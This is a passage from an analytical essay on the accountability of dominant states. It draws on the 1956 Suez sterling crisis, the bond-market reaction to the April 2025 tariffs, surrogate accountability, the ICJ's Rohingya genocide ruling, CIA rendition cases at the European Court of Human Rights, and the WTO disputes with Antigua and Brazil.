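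Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, but the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, still could not get American help. He warned Washington that a collapse of sterling could give communism a victory. The Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, replied that the United States would support Britain when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". On 3 December the cabinet said it would withdraw its troops by 22 December. The same day Humphrey proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF at once and have another $739 million on call, far more than he had been willing to consider that morning. Macmillan had to announce on 4 December that the reserves had fallen below the floor, but the run on the pound stopped.

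Investors betting against the exchange rate left Britain in need of a rescue, and the American government, which had the decisive voice in the IMF, attached a condition to it. The investors would have made the same bet if the war had been popular, but Humphrey applied a standard that most of the world had just voted for, and lifted the penalty when Britain met it. That comes close to accountability, although the United States also had its own reasons to want the British out, including its standing in the Arab world. Other pressures mattered too, since the Soviet Union had threatened Britain and France, and France left Egypt without a currency crisis of its own. Still, the timing of the British decision on 3 December is hard to explain without the pressure on its reserves.

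Egyptians gained from this, though they had no influence over sterling and took no part in the talks. The General Assembly vote alone had not moved British troops. Moving them required pressure from a state that could supply dollars, which Britain could not create itself.

No one can do this to the United States today, because it borrows in dollars and its central bank, the Federal Reserve, can create them. Issuing a reserve currency was not enough to protect Britain in 1956, because it had promised to exchange pounds for dollars at a fixed price. The United States once made a similar promise, which let foreign governments swap their dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, and France did so in large quantities in the 1960s. President Nixon ended the arrangement on 15 August 1971. The United States later did much the same with the International Court of Justice, withdrawing from a commitment that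 other governments had begun to use.

So Grant and Keohane are right about funders. A dominant state may accept other governments' money, but it doesn't need it. In the Gulf War, the contributors had more to fear from a quarrel than the United States did.

### What bond investors look at

The second half of their claim, that large states do not depend on markets, is much less secure. Investors may demand higher interest from governments whose policies they dislike, a point for which the article cites the political scientist Layna Mosley. For her book *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003), Mosley examined which policies those are by interviewing professional fund managers and comparing their accounts with the interest rates that governments paid.

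She found that investors put strong but narrow pressure on rich countries. They reacted sharply to inflation and the size of the government's deficit, but cared little about how the government raised or spent its money. A fund manager who covers twenty countries wants a small set of figures that are easy to compare, and few managers expected a rich democracy to default. The pressure on poorer countries was both strong and broad. Default was a real possibility there, so investors also watched taxes, labour laws and elections.

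Investors may do little to discipline powerful states, because they look most closely at weak ones. The boat strikes, for example, don't affect inflation or the deficit enough for investors to notice.

The United States has more room than other rich countries to resist pressure from lenders and investors. About 57% of the world's foreign currency reserves were in dollars in late 2025, and banks and companies everywhere use American government bonds (Treasuries) to store money safely and as security for loans. The economists Arvind Krishnamurthy and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated in 2012 that the safety of Treasuries and the ease of selling them had lowered the government's borrowing costs by about 0.7 percentage points on average since 1926. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a French finance minister of the 1960s, called the dollar's position an "exorbitant privilege".

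The privilege is most valuable in a crisis, even one that the United States has caused. In August 2011, after Congress had nearly refused to let the government borrow more, the rating agency Standard & Poor's took away its top credit rating. Frightened investors bought Treasuries, and the yield (the annual return that buyers demand) on ten-year bonds fell from 2.58% to 2.17% in three trading days. In Britain, by contrast, yields jumped in September 2022 after Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The Bank of England had to step in, and Truss announced her resignation within a month.

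### April 2025

On 2 April 2025, after American markets had closed, Trump announced a 10% tariff on nearly all imports and higher rates, up to 50%, for dozens of countries. The 10% tariff began on 5 April and the higher rates on 9 April. The yields in this table are the US Treasury's daily figures.

| Date | Ten-year yield | S&P 500 share index at close | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 4.20% | 5,671 | Trump announces the tariffs |
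| 4 April | 4.01% | 5,074 | China announces a 34% tariff in reply |
| 8 April | 4.26% | 4,983 | Higher rates due at midnight |
| 9 April | 4.34% | 5,457 | Higher rates begin, and Trump suspends most of them about 13 hours later |
| 11 April | 4.48% | 5,363 | China raises its tariff to 125% |

For the first two days investors behaved as they had in 2011, selling shares and buying Treasuries, so yields fell. Then they sold Treasuries as well. The dollar also fell, with the euro rising from about $1.08 on 2 April to $1.13 on 11 April. In *Dollar Upheaval* (2025), Zhengyang Jiang, Arvind Krishnamurthy and colleagues contrast this with earlier crises, in which the dollar usually rose, and argue that investors had become less willing to pay extra for the safety of American assets.

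On 9 April, Trump suspended the higher tariff rates for 90 days for every country except China. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people had been "getting a little queasy". His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the next day that events in the Treasury market had made the decision somewhat more urgent. Other officials said that Trump had planned the pause all along, which is hard to believe because he suspended the rates on the day they took effect.

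The yield was not unusually high, since it had been 4.79% in mid-January. People were worried by the speed of the change and the possibility that investors would stop treating Treasuries as a refuge. The public held almost $29 trillion of federal debt, so half a percentage point more on all of it would eventually cost around $145 billion a year, which is enough to get a president's attention. But share prices had also fallen by 12% in four trading days, business leaders were predicting a recession and Republican senators were complaining. Nobody can separate the effects of these pressures, and the bond market was probably the last of them.

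It is also unclear whether anyone was passing judgement on the tariffs. Roberto Perli, who manages the Federal Reserve's holdings of securities, said in May that some hedge funds had used borrowed money to bet that Treasuries would outperform related contracts, and had to abandon those bets as prices moved. Foreign holdings of Treasuries barely fell, from $9.05 trillion at the end of March to $9.01 trillion at the end of April, according to Treasury data. In *US dollar's slide in April 2025* (2025), Hyun Song Shin, Philip Wooldridge and Dora Xia of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, attribute part of the dollar's decline to investors outside the United States who kept their American assets but insured themselves against a weaker dollar, which involves selling dollars.

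This looks more like a negotiation constraint than accountability, because a government that borrows constantly needs lenders to agree to its terms. It did limit American conduct, though only temporarily, and to that extent Grant and Keohane's claim about markets is wrong. In August 2025 the administration imposed new tariffs of 10% to 41% on most countries. Investors had had four months to get used to the idea, and share prices were close to record highs.

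### Investors as accidental protectors

The moral objection is that investors punish policies for threatening their returns, which is separate from whether those policies harm outsiders. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was about to harm Iraqis far more than the tariffs of 2025 harmed anyone. Yet as the United States prepared to invade, the S&P 500 gained about 12% between 11 and 21 March, partly because investors were relieved that months of uncertainty were ending.

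Investors can also punish a government for trying to help foreigners. On 5 May 2021 the Biden administration said it would support suspending patents on Covid vaccines so that poorer countries could make their own. Shares in Moderna, one of the main manufacturers, fell by about 6% that day. The policy had cost American shareholders money, but the administration didn't withdraw its support.

The two interests coincided in the case of Lesotho, a southern African country of about 2.3 million people whose factories sew jeans for American shops. On 2 April 2025 it received the highest new tariff rate, 50%. Its workers had no vote in the United States, and its government had nothing to threaten Washington with. Investors sold Treasuries over the following week, probably few of them with Lesotho in mind, and Washington then suspended the rate along with the others. In August it came back as 15%.

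The best reply to the objection is that a garment worker who keeps her job benefits whatever the bond traders' motives were. This is a strong reply when the alternative is no protection at all, but the same case shows its limits. American buyers had already cancelled or delayed orders because they did not know what the tariff would be, and in July Lesotho declared a state of disaster over unemployment. The investors who had helped in April had no reason to notice, because by then they had recovered their own losses.

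Americans own roughly four-fifths of American shares and more than two-thirds of the federal debt held by the public. The investor pressure on the United States in April 2025, which foreigners experienced as external, came largely from Americans worried about their savings, so it was closer to internal accountability than to external.

People without votes can sometimes make their mistreatment a financial risk for lenders. In the summer of 1985, during an uprising against apartheid in the black townships, the large American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing loans to South African borrowers, citing concern about risk. Other banks followed, the currency collapsed, and in September the government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. Activists had for years demanded that banks leave, but the unrest gave the banks a financial reason to do so. How much this contributed to the end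 of apartheid is still in dispute. South Africa also had to borrow in foreign currencies, as Britain did in 1956. But the crews of small boats in the Caribbean have no comparable way to alarm the holders of American bonds.

Consumers judge conduct more readily than bondholders do. After Trump threatened Canada with tariffs and suggested making it the fifty-first state, Canadians cancelled holidays in the United States, and several provinces took American alcohol off the shelves. Statistics Canada counted 35% fewer return trips by car from the United States in April 2025 than a year before. Outsiders had penalised a powerful state for how it treated them. The boycott hurt hotels in border states and distillers in Kentucky, but there is little sign that it changed policy in Washington. A tourist boycott by a country as small as Trinidad would have almost no effect.

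### Selling American debt

A foreign government might deliberately try to do what investors did by accident. Foreigners held about $9.3 trillion of Treasuries at the start of 2026, a little under a third of the federal debt held by the public. Japan had about $1.2 trillion, Britain $0.9 trillion and China $0.7 trillion, although the British figure includes a large amount that London firms hold for clients elsewhere. Governments and central banks owned less than half of the foreign total. Pension funds, insurers, banks and other private owners, who don't take instructions from a foreign ministry, owned the rest.

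A government that sold quickly would lose money on the Treasuries it still held. If Japan's bonds lose about 5% of their value when yields rise by one percentage point, which is plausible for a mixture of short and long bonds, a sale that raised yields that much would cost Japan around $60 billion. Converting the dollars from the sale into yen would strengthen the yen and make Japanese exports more expensive. Putting them into other countries' bonds would be difficult on this scale, because no other market in safe government debt is as large. The Federal Reserve could also buy what Japan sold. In March 2020 foreigners sold about $300 billion of Treasuries in a scramble for cash, and the Federal Reserve bought far more than that within weeks. Doing so when inflation was high would be riskier, so the sale would do some damage, but much of it would fall on the seller.

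On 2 May 2025 Japan's finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, said Japan's US Treasuries were among the cards it could use in trade talks with Washington. Two days later he said Japan was not considering selling them. Like the Gulf War's contributors, Japan relies on American forces for its defence, and a financial attack would also put that protection at risk.

Buying less American government debt is safer for a foreign creditor than selling what it already holds. The American government borrows close to $2 trillion a year, so it has to find new lenders as well as keep its old ones, unless faster growth (from AI, for instance) shrinks its deficits. China's holdings have fallen by almost half since 2013, when they were about $1.3 trillion, without a crisis for either country. Such a slow reduction may raise American borrowing costs a little over the years, but it is too gradual to make a president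 reconsider any particular act.

In January 2026, during the Greenland crisis, the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension said it would sell its US Treasuries, worth about $100 million. It cited the poor state of American public finances and added that the quarrel over Greenland had not made the decision harder.

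## Third parties acting for those harmed

A pension fund that disapproves of the United States can sell its Treasuries. The relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo have no such leverage, and neither do most people harmed by a powerful state. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, in *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), sees this as a problem for the standard definition of accountability, which, like Grant and Keohane's, includes a penalty for failure. Under that definition, the weak can never hold the strong to account. Rubenstein does not expect inequality to disappear soon, so she looks for a second-best form of accountability that is feasible despite it and keeps as many of the benefits as possible.

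She calls this surrogate accountability, in which a third party judges and penalises the powerful on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. A surrogate may help to set the standard, establish the facts or impose the penalty, but need not do all three. The American lawyers representing the two Trinidadian families have gathered evidence and made legal arguments, but only a judge can order the government to pay.

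### What the victims lose

Rubenstein argues that surrogate accountability provides only some of the benefits of standard accountability and is usually inferior to it. The main loss is control. Voters decide for themselves which of a government's failures matter and whether to forgive it, while people who rely on a surrogate have to hope that it makes those choices as they would.

She also argues that surrogates need their own criteria. For ordinary accountability, it may be enough to ask whether the people judging have information and can impose a penalty, but a surrogate could have both and still pursue the wrong complaint. So it also matters whether the surrogate applies a standard the victims accept, whether it will continue when the case becomes expensive, and whether the victims can stop it.

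In *Accountability as Resistance*, Dovi discusses Rubenstein's case of refugee women in West Africa who had sex with aid workers in return for help. Some of the women did not want the aid agencies to punish the men. One told investigators that if she named the worker, he would lose his job and she would have no way to feed her child. Rubenstein says firing him could not easily count as accountability *to her*, because she rejects the standard the agency is using. The agency may still be right to fire him, since he could do the same to other women, but it would be acting on their behalf or to enforce its own rules. Dovi concludes that people in this position need better choices, including the power to refuse unwelcome help. This woman needed a source of food that did not depend on the worker.

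Rubenstein adds that surrogates have some advantages. For example, they can act for people who are in hiding, afraid of reprisals or dead.

### Advocacy groups and their members

People listen to advocacy groups because they believe the groups speak for victims of injustice. But Keohane (2002) points out in *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations* that the groups answer to their members, who are usually privileged people in rich countries and learn what a group does mainly from the group itself. Because members can easily leave, a group has reason to please them, and so may prefer symbolic gestures to work that would help the people it claims to represent.

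Greenpeace's campaign against fur sealing damaged the livelihoods of indigenous hunters in the Arctic, who had little influence over the group. Greenpeace Canada apologised to them in 2014, about thirty years after the market for sealskins collapsed.

In 1995 Shell planned, with the British government's approval, to sink the Brent Spar, a floating oil-storage tank, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it, and drivers in Germany and elsewhere boycotted Shell's petrol stations. On 20 June Shell gave up the plan, hours after Prime Minister John Major had defended it in Parliament. Late in the campaign Greenpeace had claimed that more than 5,000 tonnes of oil remained on board. It apologised in September because its sampling had been wrong, and independent inspectors put the amount at about 100 tonnes. Greenpeace maintained that its main objection, to using the sea as a dump, did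 not depend on the figure. The boycott began before Greenpeace published the figure, so the error probably didn't decide the outcome.

Keohane cites the episode as evidence that advocacy groups depend on their credibility and would lose it if they made many such mistakes. This check works when someone can expose the mistake. Shell had engineers who could check the figure and newspapers that would print the result, whereas the Arctic hunters had far less access to Greenpeace's supporters. Groups that criticise powerful states for ignoring distant people can therefore ignore such people themselves.

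Keohane worries less about advocacy groups than about states, because the groups are much weaker. He says none of them could survive a fraction of the criticism that the United States receives. Making them answer to international organisations would put them under the influence of governments and so weaken their greatest virtue, their independence.

The Brent Spar campaign reversed a decision that a government had approved by reducing a company's sales, but the American armed forces have no customers to lose. The United States can also penalise groups that help to investigate it or its allies, as when it sanctioned Palestinian organisations that had worked with the International Criminal Court.

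### The Gambia sues for the Rohingya

Another government, unlike an advocacy group, can sue at the International Court of Justice. In November 2019 The Gambia, a West African country of fewer than three million people, sued Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar's army had attacked Rohingya villages in 2017 and driven more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh.

The Rohingya lived in Myanmar, so they were not outsiders in quite the way Trinidadians are to the United States, but Myanmar denied most of them citizenship and excluded them from voting in 2015. Aung San Suu Kyi, its elected civilian leader, went to The Hague to defend the country, and crowds at home rallied in her support.

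The Gambia and Myanmar had both joined the Genocide Convention, which sends disputes about genocide to the International Court of Justice. Myanmar argued that The Gambia could not use this clause because it had suffered no injury and none of the victims were Gambian. Bangladesh, where most of the refugees were, was the natural country to bring the case, but it had joined the convention on terms that kept it from doing so.

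The International Court of Justice (2022), in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, rejected that argument. Members of the convention share an interest in preventing genocide, rather than exchanging favours as they would in a trade treaty, so each owes its obligations to all the others. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes partes*, "towards all the parties". Any member can therefore sue another without showing a special interest, whatever the victims' nationality. The Court also reasoned that the victims of genocide are often citizens of the state that commits it, so if only an injured state could sue, in many cases nobody could.

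Myanmar also claimed that The Gambia was a proxy for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a body of 57 mostly Muslim-majority countries. It said the OIC was paying all the legal costs. The Court said that a state may accept money and political support for a case and still be the one bringing it. It also considered The Gambia's motives irrelevant to whether the Court could hear the case.

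### What the Rohingya have received

On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had found a state responsible for that crime. It found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya. It ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely, prosecute those responsible and pay compensation, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The Court will set the amount later.

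Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) explains that the Court found genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The Court rejected Myanmar's claim that it had been fighting insurgents and ruled out an intention merely to drive people away. That reasoning could affect other genocide cases. However, Guinee360's *Génocide contre les Rohingya* (2026) reports that the judges did not find that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide.

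So far the Rohingya have received official recognition of what happened to them, but no money and no safe way home. Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017 and is now president, said that Myanmar would not comply with requirements it considered "inappropriate", according to the Associated Press's *Myanmar vows to defy ‘inappropriate’ measures in Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026). He did not say which ones. Even a willing government would struggle to carry out the order on the Rohingya's return, because a rebel force, the Arakan Army, now controls most of the region they came from. Human Rights Watch accuses the rebels of subjecting the Rohingya to forced labour and other abuses.

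The great powers have made it easier to defy the International Court of Justice. On the day of its judgment on Myanmar, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping declared that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. Myanmar's spokeswoman cited the declaration the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). The Security Council, where all three countries have a veto, has never enforced a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

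Critics of the Court might call the result symbolic. A February 2026 article on Verfassungsblog, a legal website, warned that a judgment limited to condemnation could become a substitute for repairing the harm. The Court went further and ordered reparations, but whether they are made depends on governments that trade with Myanmar or sell it weapons.

Third parties cannot use The Gambia's route to sue the United States, and Venezuela could not use it either. The route is also unavailable against China, which joined the convention on a similar condition. Russia dropped its condition in 1989, so Ukraine could sue it in 2022.

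### South Africa v. Israel

South Africa used the same clause to sue Israel in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. In January 2024 the Court found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians were plausible, which is not a finding that genocide was plausible. It ordered Israel to let in aid and take steps to prevent genocidal acts, and issued further orders in March and May. The May order required Israel to halt operations in Rafah that might bring about the destruction of Palestinians there. Israel continued its operations, saying they complied with the order.

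Israel filed its defence in March 2026, after the Court had twice extended its deadline, and objected to the Court's jurisdiction. South Africa asked for a second round of written arguments, which Israel thought unnecessary, according to JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case*. South Africa's reply is due in November 2027 and Israel's response by 22 May 2029, according to SAnews' *Presidency notes latest ICJ order in South Africa’s genocide case against Israel*. The Court must then hold hearings and reach a decision. Meanwhile, South Africa gave the judges a dossier in August 2026 on Israel's alleged failure to obey the three orders, according to *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel’s non-compliance* (2026), a statement from its foreign ministry, DIRCO.

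Israel is not dominant in the way the United States is, though American support protects it. People in Gaza needed protection during the fighting. The emergency orders were the only part of the case that could have provided it, and the Court could not enforce them.

### Reaching the helpers of the United States

A court that has no power over a dominant state may have power over the smaller states that help it. The main example is the CIA's secret detention programme after the attacks of September 2001. The agency seized suspects abroad and either held them in secret prisons or handed them to other governments, and it relied on European countries for airports, police and buildings. Those countries are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so anyone of any nationality within their jurisdiction can sue them at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

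Macedonian police stopped Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, at the border on 31 December 2003, apparently because his name resembled a suspect's. They held him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days and then handed him to a CIA team at the airport. The team beat and stripped him and flew him to Afghanistan, where the CIA held him for four months. When the agency realised its mistake, it left him on a road in Albania. American courts dismissed his suit on the ground that hearing it would expose state secrets.

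Macedonia denied his story, but in Strasbourg his lawyers had flight records, an analysis of his hair by German investigators and a sworn statement from a former Macedonian interior minister. In December 2012 all seventeen judges ruled for him. They called his treatment at the airport torture and held Macedonia responsible because its officials had been there and done nothing to stop it. They also held it responsible for his captivity in Afghanistan, since it had handed him over despite the obvious risk. In 2018 Macedonia's foreign minister apologised to him.

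Poland had let the CIA run a secret prison at Stare Kiejkuty. The CIA used it to hold Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi accused of planning the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, and Abu Zubaydah, a Palestinian it wrongly believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. The Strasbourg court ruled against Poland in both men's cases in July 2014 and later ruled similarly against Romania and Lithuania. These were the payments it ordered in the Macedonian, Polish and Italian cases.

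| Victim | State held responsible | Year | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaled El-Masri | Macedonia | 2012 | €60,000 |
| Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri | Poland | 2014 | €100,000 |
| Abu Zubaydah | Poland | 2014 | €130,000, including €30,000 for costs |
| Abu Omar and his wife | Italy | 2016 | €85,000, plus costs |

Courts convicted Americans in only one case, the kidnapping of Abu Omar, an Egyptian cleric with asylum in Italy. CIA officers seized him in Milan in February 2003 and flew him to Egypt, where officials tortured him. Italian prosecutors identified the kidnappers largely from their mobile phone records. Italy's courts eventually convicted 26 Americans in their absence, all but one of them working for the CIA, and ordered them to pay Abu Omar and his wife €1.5 million in provisional damages.

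### How the United States responded

The United States did not hand over any of the convicted Americans, and Italian governments hardly tried to have them extradited. Two Italian presidents pardoned some of the Americans or shortened their sentences. None served a prison sentence in Italy, but a conviction made it risky to travel in Europe, and one former officer, Sabrina De Sousa, was arrested in Portugal. Germany issued warrants for 13 people over El-Masri's abduction but dropped its attempt to extradite them after Washington made clear it would refuse.

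The United States also withheld evidence. When Polish prosecutors were investigating the secret prison, Abu Zubaydah's lawyers asked an American court to make two former CIA contractors testify. The Supreme Court refused in 2022, accepting the government's argument that their testimony would reveal state secrets, although the Strasbourg court had already found that the prison existed. The Strasbourg court had also told Poland to seek an assurance that al-Nashiri would not face the death penalty. Poland asked for one but did not get it. Both men were still in Guantanamo when Poland paid them in 2015.

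The judgments came too late to have closed the prisons. President Bush acknowledged the programme in September 2006 and moved its remaining prisoners to Guantanamo, and President Obama formally ended CIA detention in January 2009. The Milan court convicted the first Americans in November 2009, and El-Masri won his case in 2012.

Still, putting pressure on helpers is a sound idea. In 2014 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that by 2006 the CIA had largely lost its ability to run prisons abroad because of press reports, legal and congressional concerns, and other countries' unwillingness to host them. Host governments could therefore restrain the United States even though their courts could not. The later judgments give governments asked for similar help another reason to refuse, because they may have to pay damages and see their officials named.

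Suing those who help a powerful state would not restrain the boat strikes much, because American forces need little help with them. Trinidad and Tobago withdrew from the American Convention on Human Rights in the late 1990s, so its citizens cannot take its government to the region's human rights court, as El-Masri took Macedonia to the European Court of Human Rights. In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Cisco* ruling has closed the main route for foreigners to sue companies that help commit abuses.

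### Choosing for other people

The objection that surrogates are paternalistic is stronger in some cases than in others. El-Masri brought his own case, decided what to complain about and could have withdrawn it, while the judges supplied the power he lacked. The Rohingya had less control. Many of them supported the case, and some travelled thousands of miles to hear the judgment, but only The Gambia could bring it. The Court let The Gambia seek reparations on the victims' behalf, so The Gambia will also negotiate or argue over the amount. Nicaragua dropped its own claim against the United States in 1991 while seeking American aid. The Gambia could be similarly tempted to give up the Rohingya's claim, and they would have no formal way to stop it. The Court could reduce this risk by requiring evidence of the victims' wishes before it accepts a settlement.

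Surrogates also choose whom to help. In March 2019, according to Myanmar, the OIC's foreign ministers endorsed the plan to sue over the Rohingya. At the same meeting they commended China for its care of its Muslim citizens, at a time when China was holding large numbers of Uyghurs in camps. South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave the country in 2015 despite an international warrant for his arrest on charges that included genocide.

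The usual reply to complaints about selective concern is that a guilty government has no right to escape judgment just because others have. That is a good answer to Myanmar, but it does nothing for the Uyghurs, who are the ones with a complaint. Surrogates will tend to neglect the victims of the most powerful states, because those states are the most able to reward silence and punish interference.

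Some surrogates are in a poor position to judge others. In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice for supplying weapons to Israel, a year after UN investigators had accused Nicaragua's own government of crimes against humanity. The Court refused to order emergency measures but kept the case. A complaint can be true even if the state bringing it has a bad motive, and judges can test the evidence whoever brings it. This is a strong reason to prefer surrogates who must persuade an independent court over those who act as both prosecutor and judge, such as a government imposing sanctions.

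A surrogate's motives affect whether it will persevere. The Gambia's justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had worked on prosecutions at the UN tribunal for Rwanda and met Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh before his country sued. The Gambia had recently emerged from a dictatorship, and its government said that a nation that had sought justice for itself could not stand aside. The Gambia pursued the case for seven years, with other governments' support.

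In February 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to American aid to South Africa, citing among his reasons its genocide case against Israel and a South African land law. The United States had been giving more than $400 million a year, much of it for treating and preventing HIV. South Africa continued the case, and patients who had no part in the decision lost services at clinics the money had supported.

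## Whether a state with no equal can be held to account

A sceptic would say that losing aid, as South Africa did, is what happens to anyone who tries to judge a dominant state or its friends, and that it is therefore pointless to speak of holding such a state to account. The argument has four steps:

- Nobody can hold a state accountable without being able to impose a cost on it.
- Imposing a cost takes power.
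- Nobody has the power to impose a cost that a dominant state must heed.
- So a dominant state is not accountable to anyone.

Keohane gives Stalin as an example. The Soviet constitution let the Supreme Soviet appoint and dismiss the government, so it had recognised authority to judge Stalin, but it had no way to punish him. Keohane concludes that a ruler in this position does not even have to explain his policies.

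He also calls the link between accountability and power a truism, because it follows from his definition. This exposes a weakness in the argument. The second step is true by definition if "power" just means the ability to penalize a state, but then it doesn't establish who has that ability. If "power" means strength comparable to the state's own, the step is a substantive claim that may be false. The argument sounds convincing partly because the two meanings are easy to confuse.

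In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet party leadership removed him. None of them was his equal, but they acted together, and the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet approved his departure as head of government. The formal procedure had been useless against Stalin, but it worked once enough people could use it safely.

### Antigua and Brazil against the United States

Two trade disputes make a good test, because the United States lost both at the World Trade Organization. The WTO does not impose fines. If the losing government fails to comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by putting tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the harm the winner suffered, but the winner has to carry it out itself.

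Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, had encouraged online gambling companies to depend less on tourism. American laws kept these companies from taking bets from Americans, and Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. According to *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a chronology by the Office of the US Trade Representative, the WTO found that the United States had promised to open its gambling market to foreign firms. The appeal judges accepted that the United States could ban online betting to protect public morals, but found it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American firms taking remote bets on horse races. The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and in 2007 a WTO panel found that it had not complied.

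Antigua asked to retaliate against the United States by $3.4 billion a year. American lawyers replied in USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) that this was nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product, and that Antigua had lost at most $0.5 million a year. The arbitrators set the figure at $21 million, mainly because they counted only losses from horse-race betting.

The arbitrators then had to decide how so small a country could retaliate. Antigua bought roughly $100 million of services a year from American companies. According to WTO's *United States* (2007), restricting those purchases would have made transport, insurance and telephone services more expensive for Antiguans, with little effect on the United States. The arbitrators instead let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights, patents and trademarks. It could then have sold American films and music without paying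 their owners.

The WTO gave Antigua final permission to retaliate in 2013, but Antigua has never done so. Lumsden (2018) describes how it tried instead to negotiate a cash settlement and failed. In a 2017 statement to the WTO, published by Intellectual Property Watch (2017), Antigua said the American offer came to less than $2 million, which was less than it had spent on bringing the case. The United States blamed Antigua for blocking a separate offer to open other service markets in compensation. Wilkinson (2026) reported in August that Washington still would not pay. The United States doesn't strictly owe Antigua a fixed sum, because the arbitrators authorised retaliation and did not order a payment. But if Antigua had used its full allowance every year since 2013, the total would now be close to $300 million.

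Brazil's complaint concerned American subsidies to cotton growers and government guarantees on loans to foreigners buying American crops. Brazil asked for $2.681 billion in retaliation, and in August 2009 the arbitrators allowed $294.7 million, according to McGivern (2009). Half of this was for the loan guarantees, Raja reported, and that half would rise or fall with the size of the programme. Using 2008 figures, the total was $829.3 million. That put Brazil above the threshold at which it could also retaliate through intellectual property or services, as Grossman and Sykes explain in *Optimal Retaliation in the WTO*.

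Brazil announced that it would start retaliating on 6 April 2010. Congressional Research Service (2011) says the threat led to intense negotiations. That month the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil put off its retaliation (Congressional Research Service, *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*, 2010). Washington stopped paying in late 2013. The two governments settled a year later by signing the *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute* (USTR, 2014). The United States paid a final $300 million, limited its loan guarantees to 18 months and agreed to charge more for them. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to challenge American cotton subsidies again before October 2018. Neither side conceded the question of whether the United States had complied with the ruling.

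| | Antigua and Barbuda | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation it asked for | $3.4 billion a year | $2.681 billion in total |
| Retaliation the arbitrators allowed | $21 million a year | $294.7 million a year, rising to $829.3 million on 2008 figures |
| Retaliation it carried out | None | None |
| What the United States offered or paid | Less than $2 million, which Antigua refused | $147.3 million a year from 2010, then $300 million in 2014 |
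| Status on the US Trade Representative's website | Pending | Concluded |

### Why Brazil got paid

Brazil, unlike Antigua, had a large market that it could close to US exporters. When the cotton dispute ended, the US Trade Representative, Michael Froman, said it had put "hundreds of millions of dollars in U.S. exports at risk", according to USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute*.

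Other differences may have contributed. Online gambling was a matter of criminal law, and Congress was very unlikely to legalise it to please Antigua. But Congress didn't end cotton subsidies to please Brazil either. The administration paid Brazil so that the United States could keep its subsidies, and a similar deal with Antigua would have cost a seventh as much per year. The United States most likely refused because Antigua could not make refusing expensive.

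A threat of punishment works only if carrying it out would harm the dominant state more than settling would, and if the punisher would lose less than it hopes to gain. Antigua's threat probably met neither condition. Selling pirated films would not have cost Antiguans much directly, but their economy depends on tourists, many of them American, and the US government had warned in 2013 that retaliation would damage Antigua's own interests.

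Brazil's threat met both conditions, but only up to a point. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American research group, called the 2014 settlement Brazil's "unconditional surrender" (IATP). That is too harsh, because Brazil received a total of around $800 million and tighter rules on loan guarantees. But Washington did pay for permission to keep breaking the standard, or at least to end the argument over whether it was breaking it.

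This did little for the cotton farmers of West Africa, whom the subsidies also hurt. Benin and Chad had joined Brazil's case as third parties, but their markets were too small for closing them to put pressure on the United States. The memorandum allowed Brazil to spend some of the money on cotton projects in sub-Saharan Africa, but Brazil and the United States decided whether that happened.

Brazil's economy was about a seventh the size of America's in 2010, so a state can impose costs that a much stronger one will pay to avoid. This refutes the simplest version of the sceptic's argument, but Antigua's experience supports a narrower one, that a legal right is worth about as much as its holder's ability to use it.

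### Law without a superior

Another sceptical argument is that law constrains only those who have a superior to enforce it, so international law cannot really constrain a state. The American legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson replied in *Law for States* (2009) that constitutional law has the same problem, since it is also meant to bind the state and no one stands above the state to enforce it. Courts, unlike presidents, have no armies, yet hardly anyone concludes that constitutional law is not really law. Levinson develops the comparison in his book *Law for Leviathan* (2024).

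Constitutional law sometimes binds people who could defy it. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he gave the mills back that day, although the strike he feared then went ahead. He commanded the armed forces, and the Court could not have forced him to comply.

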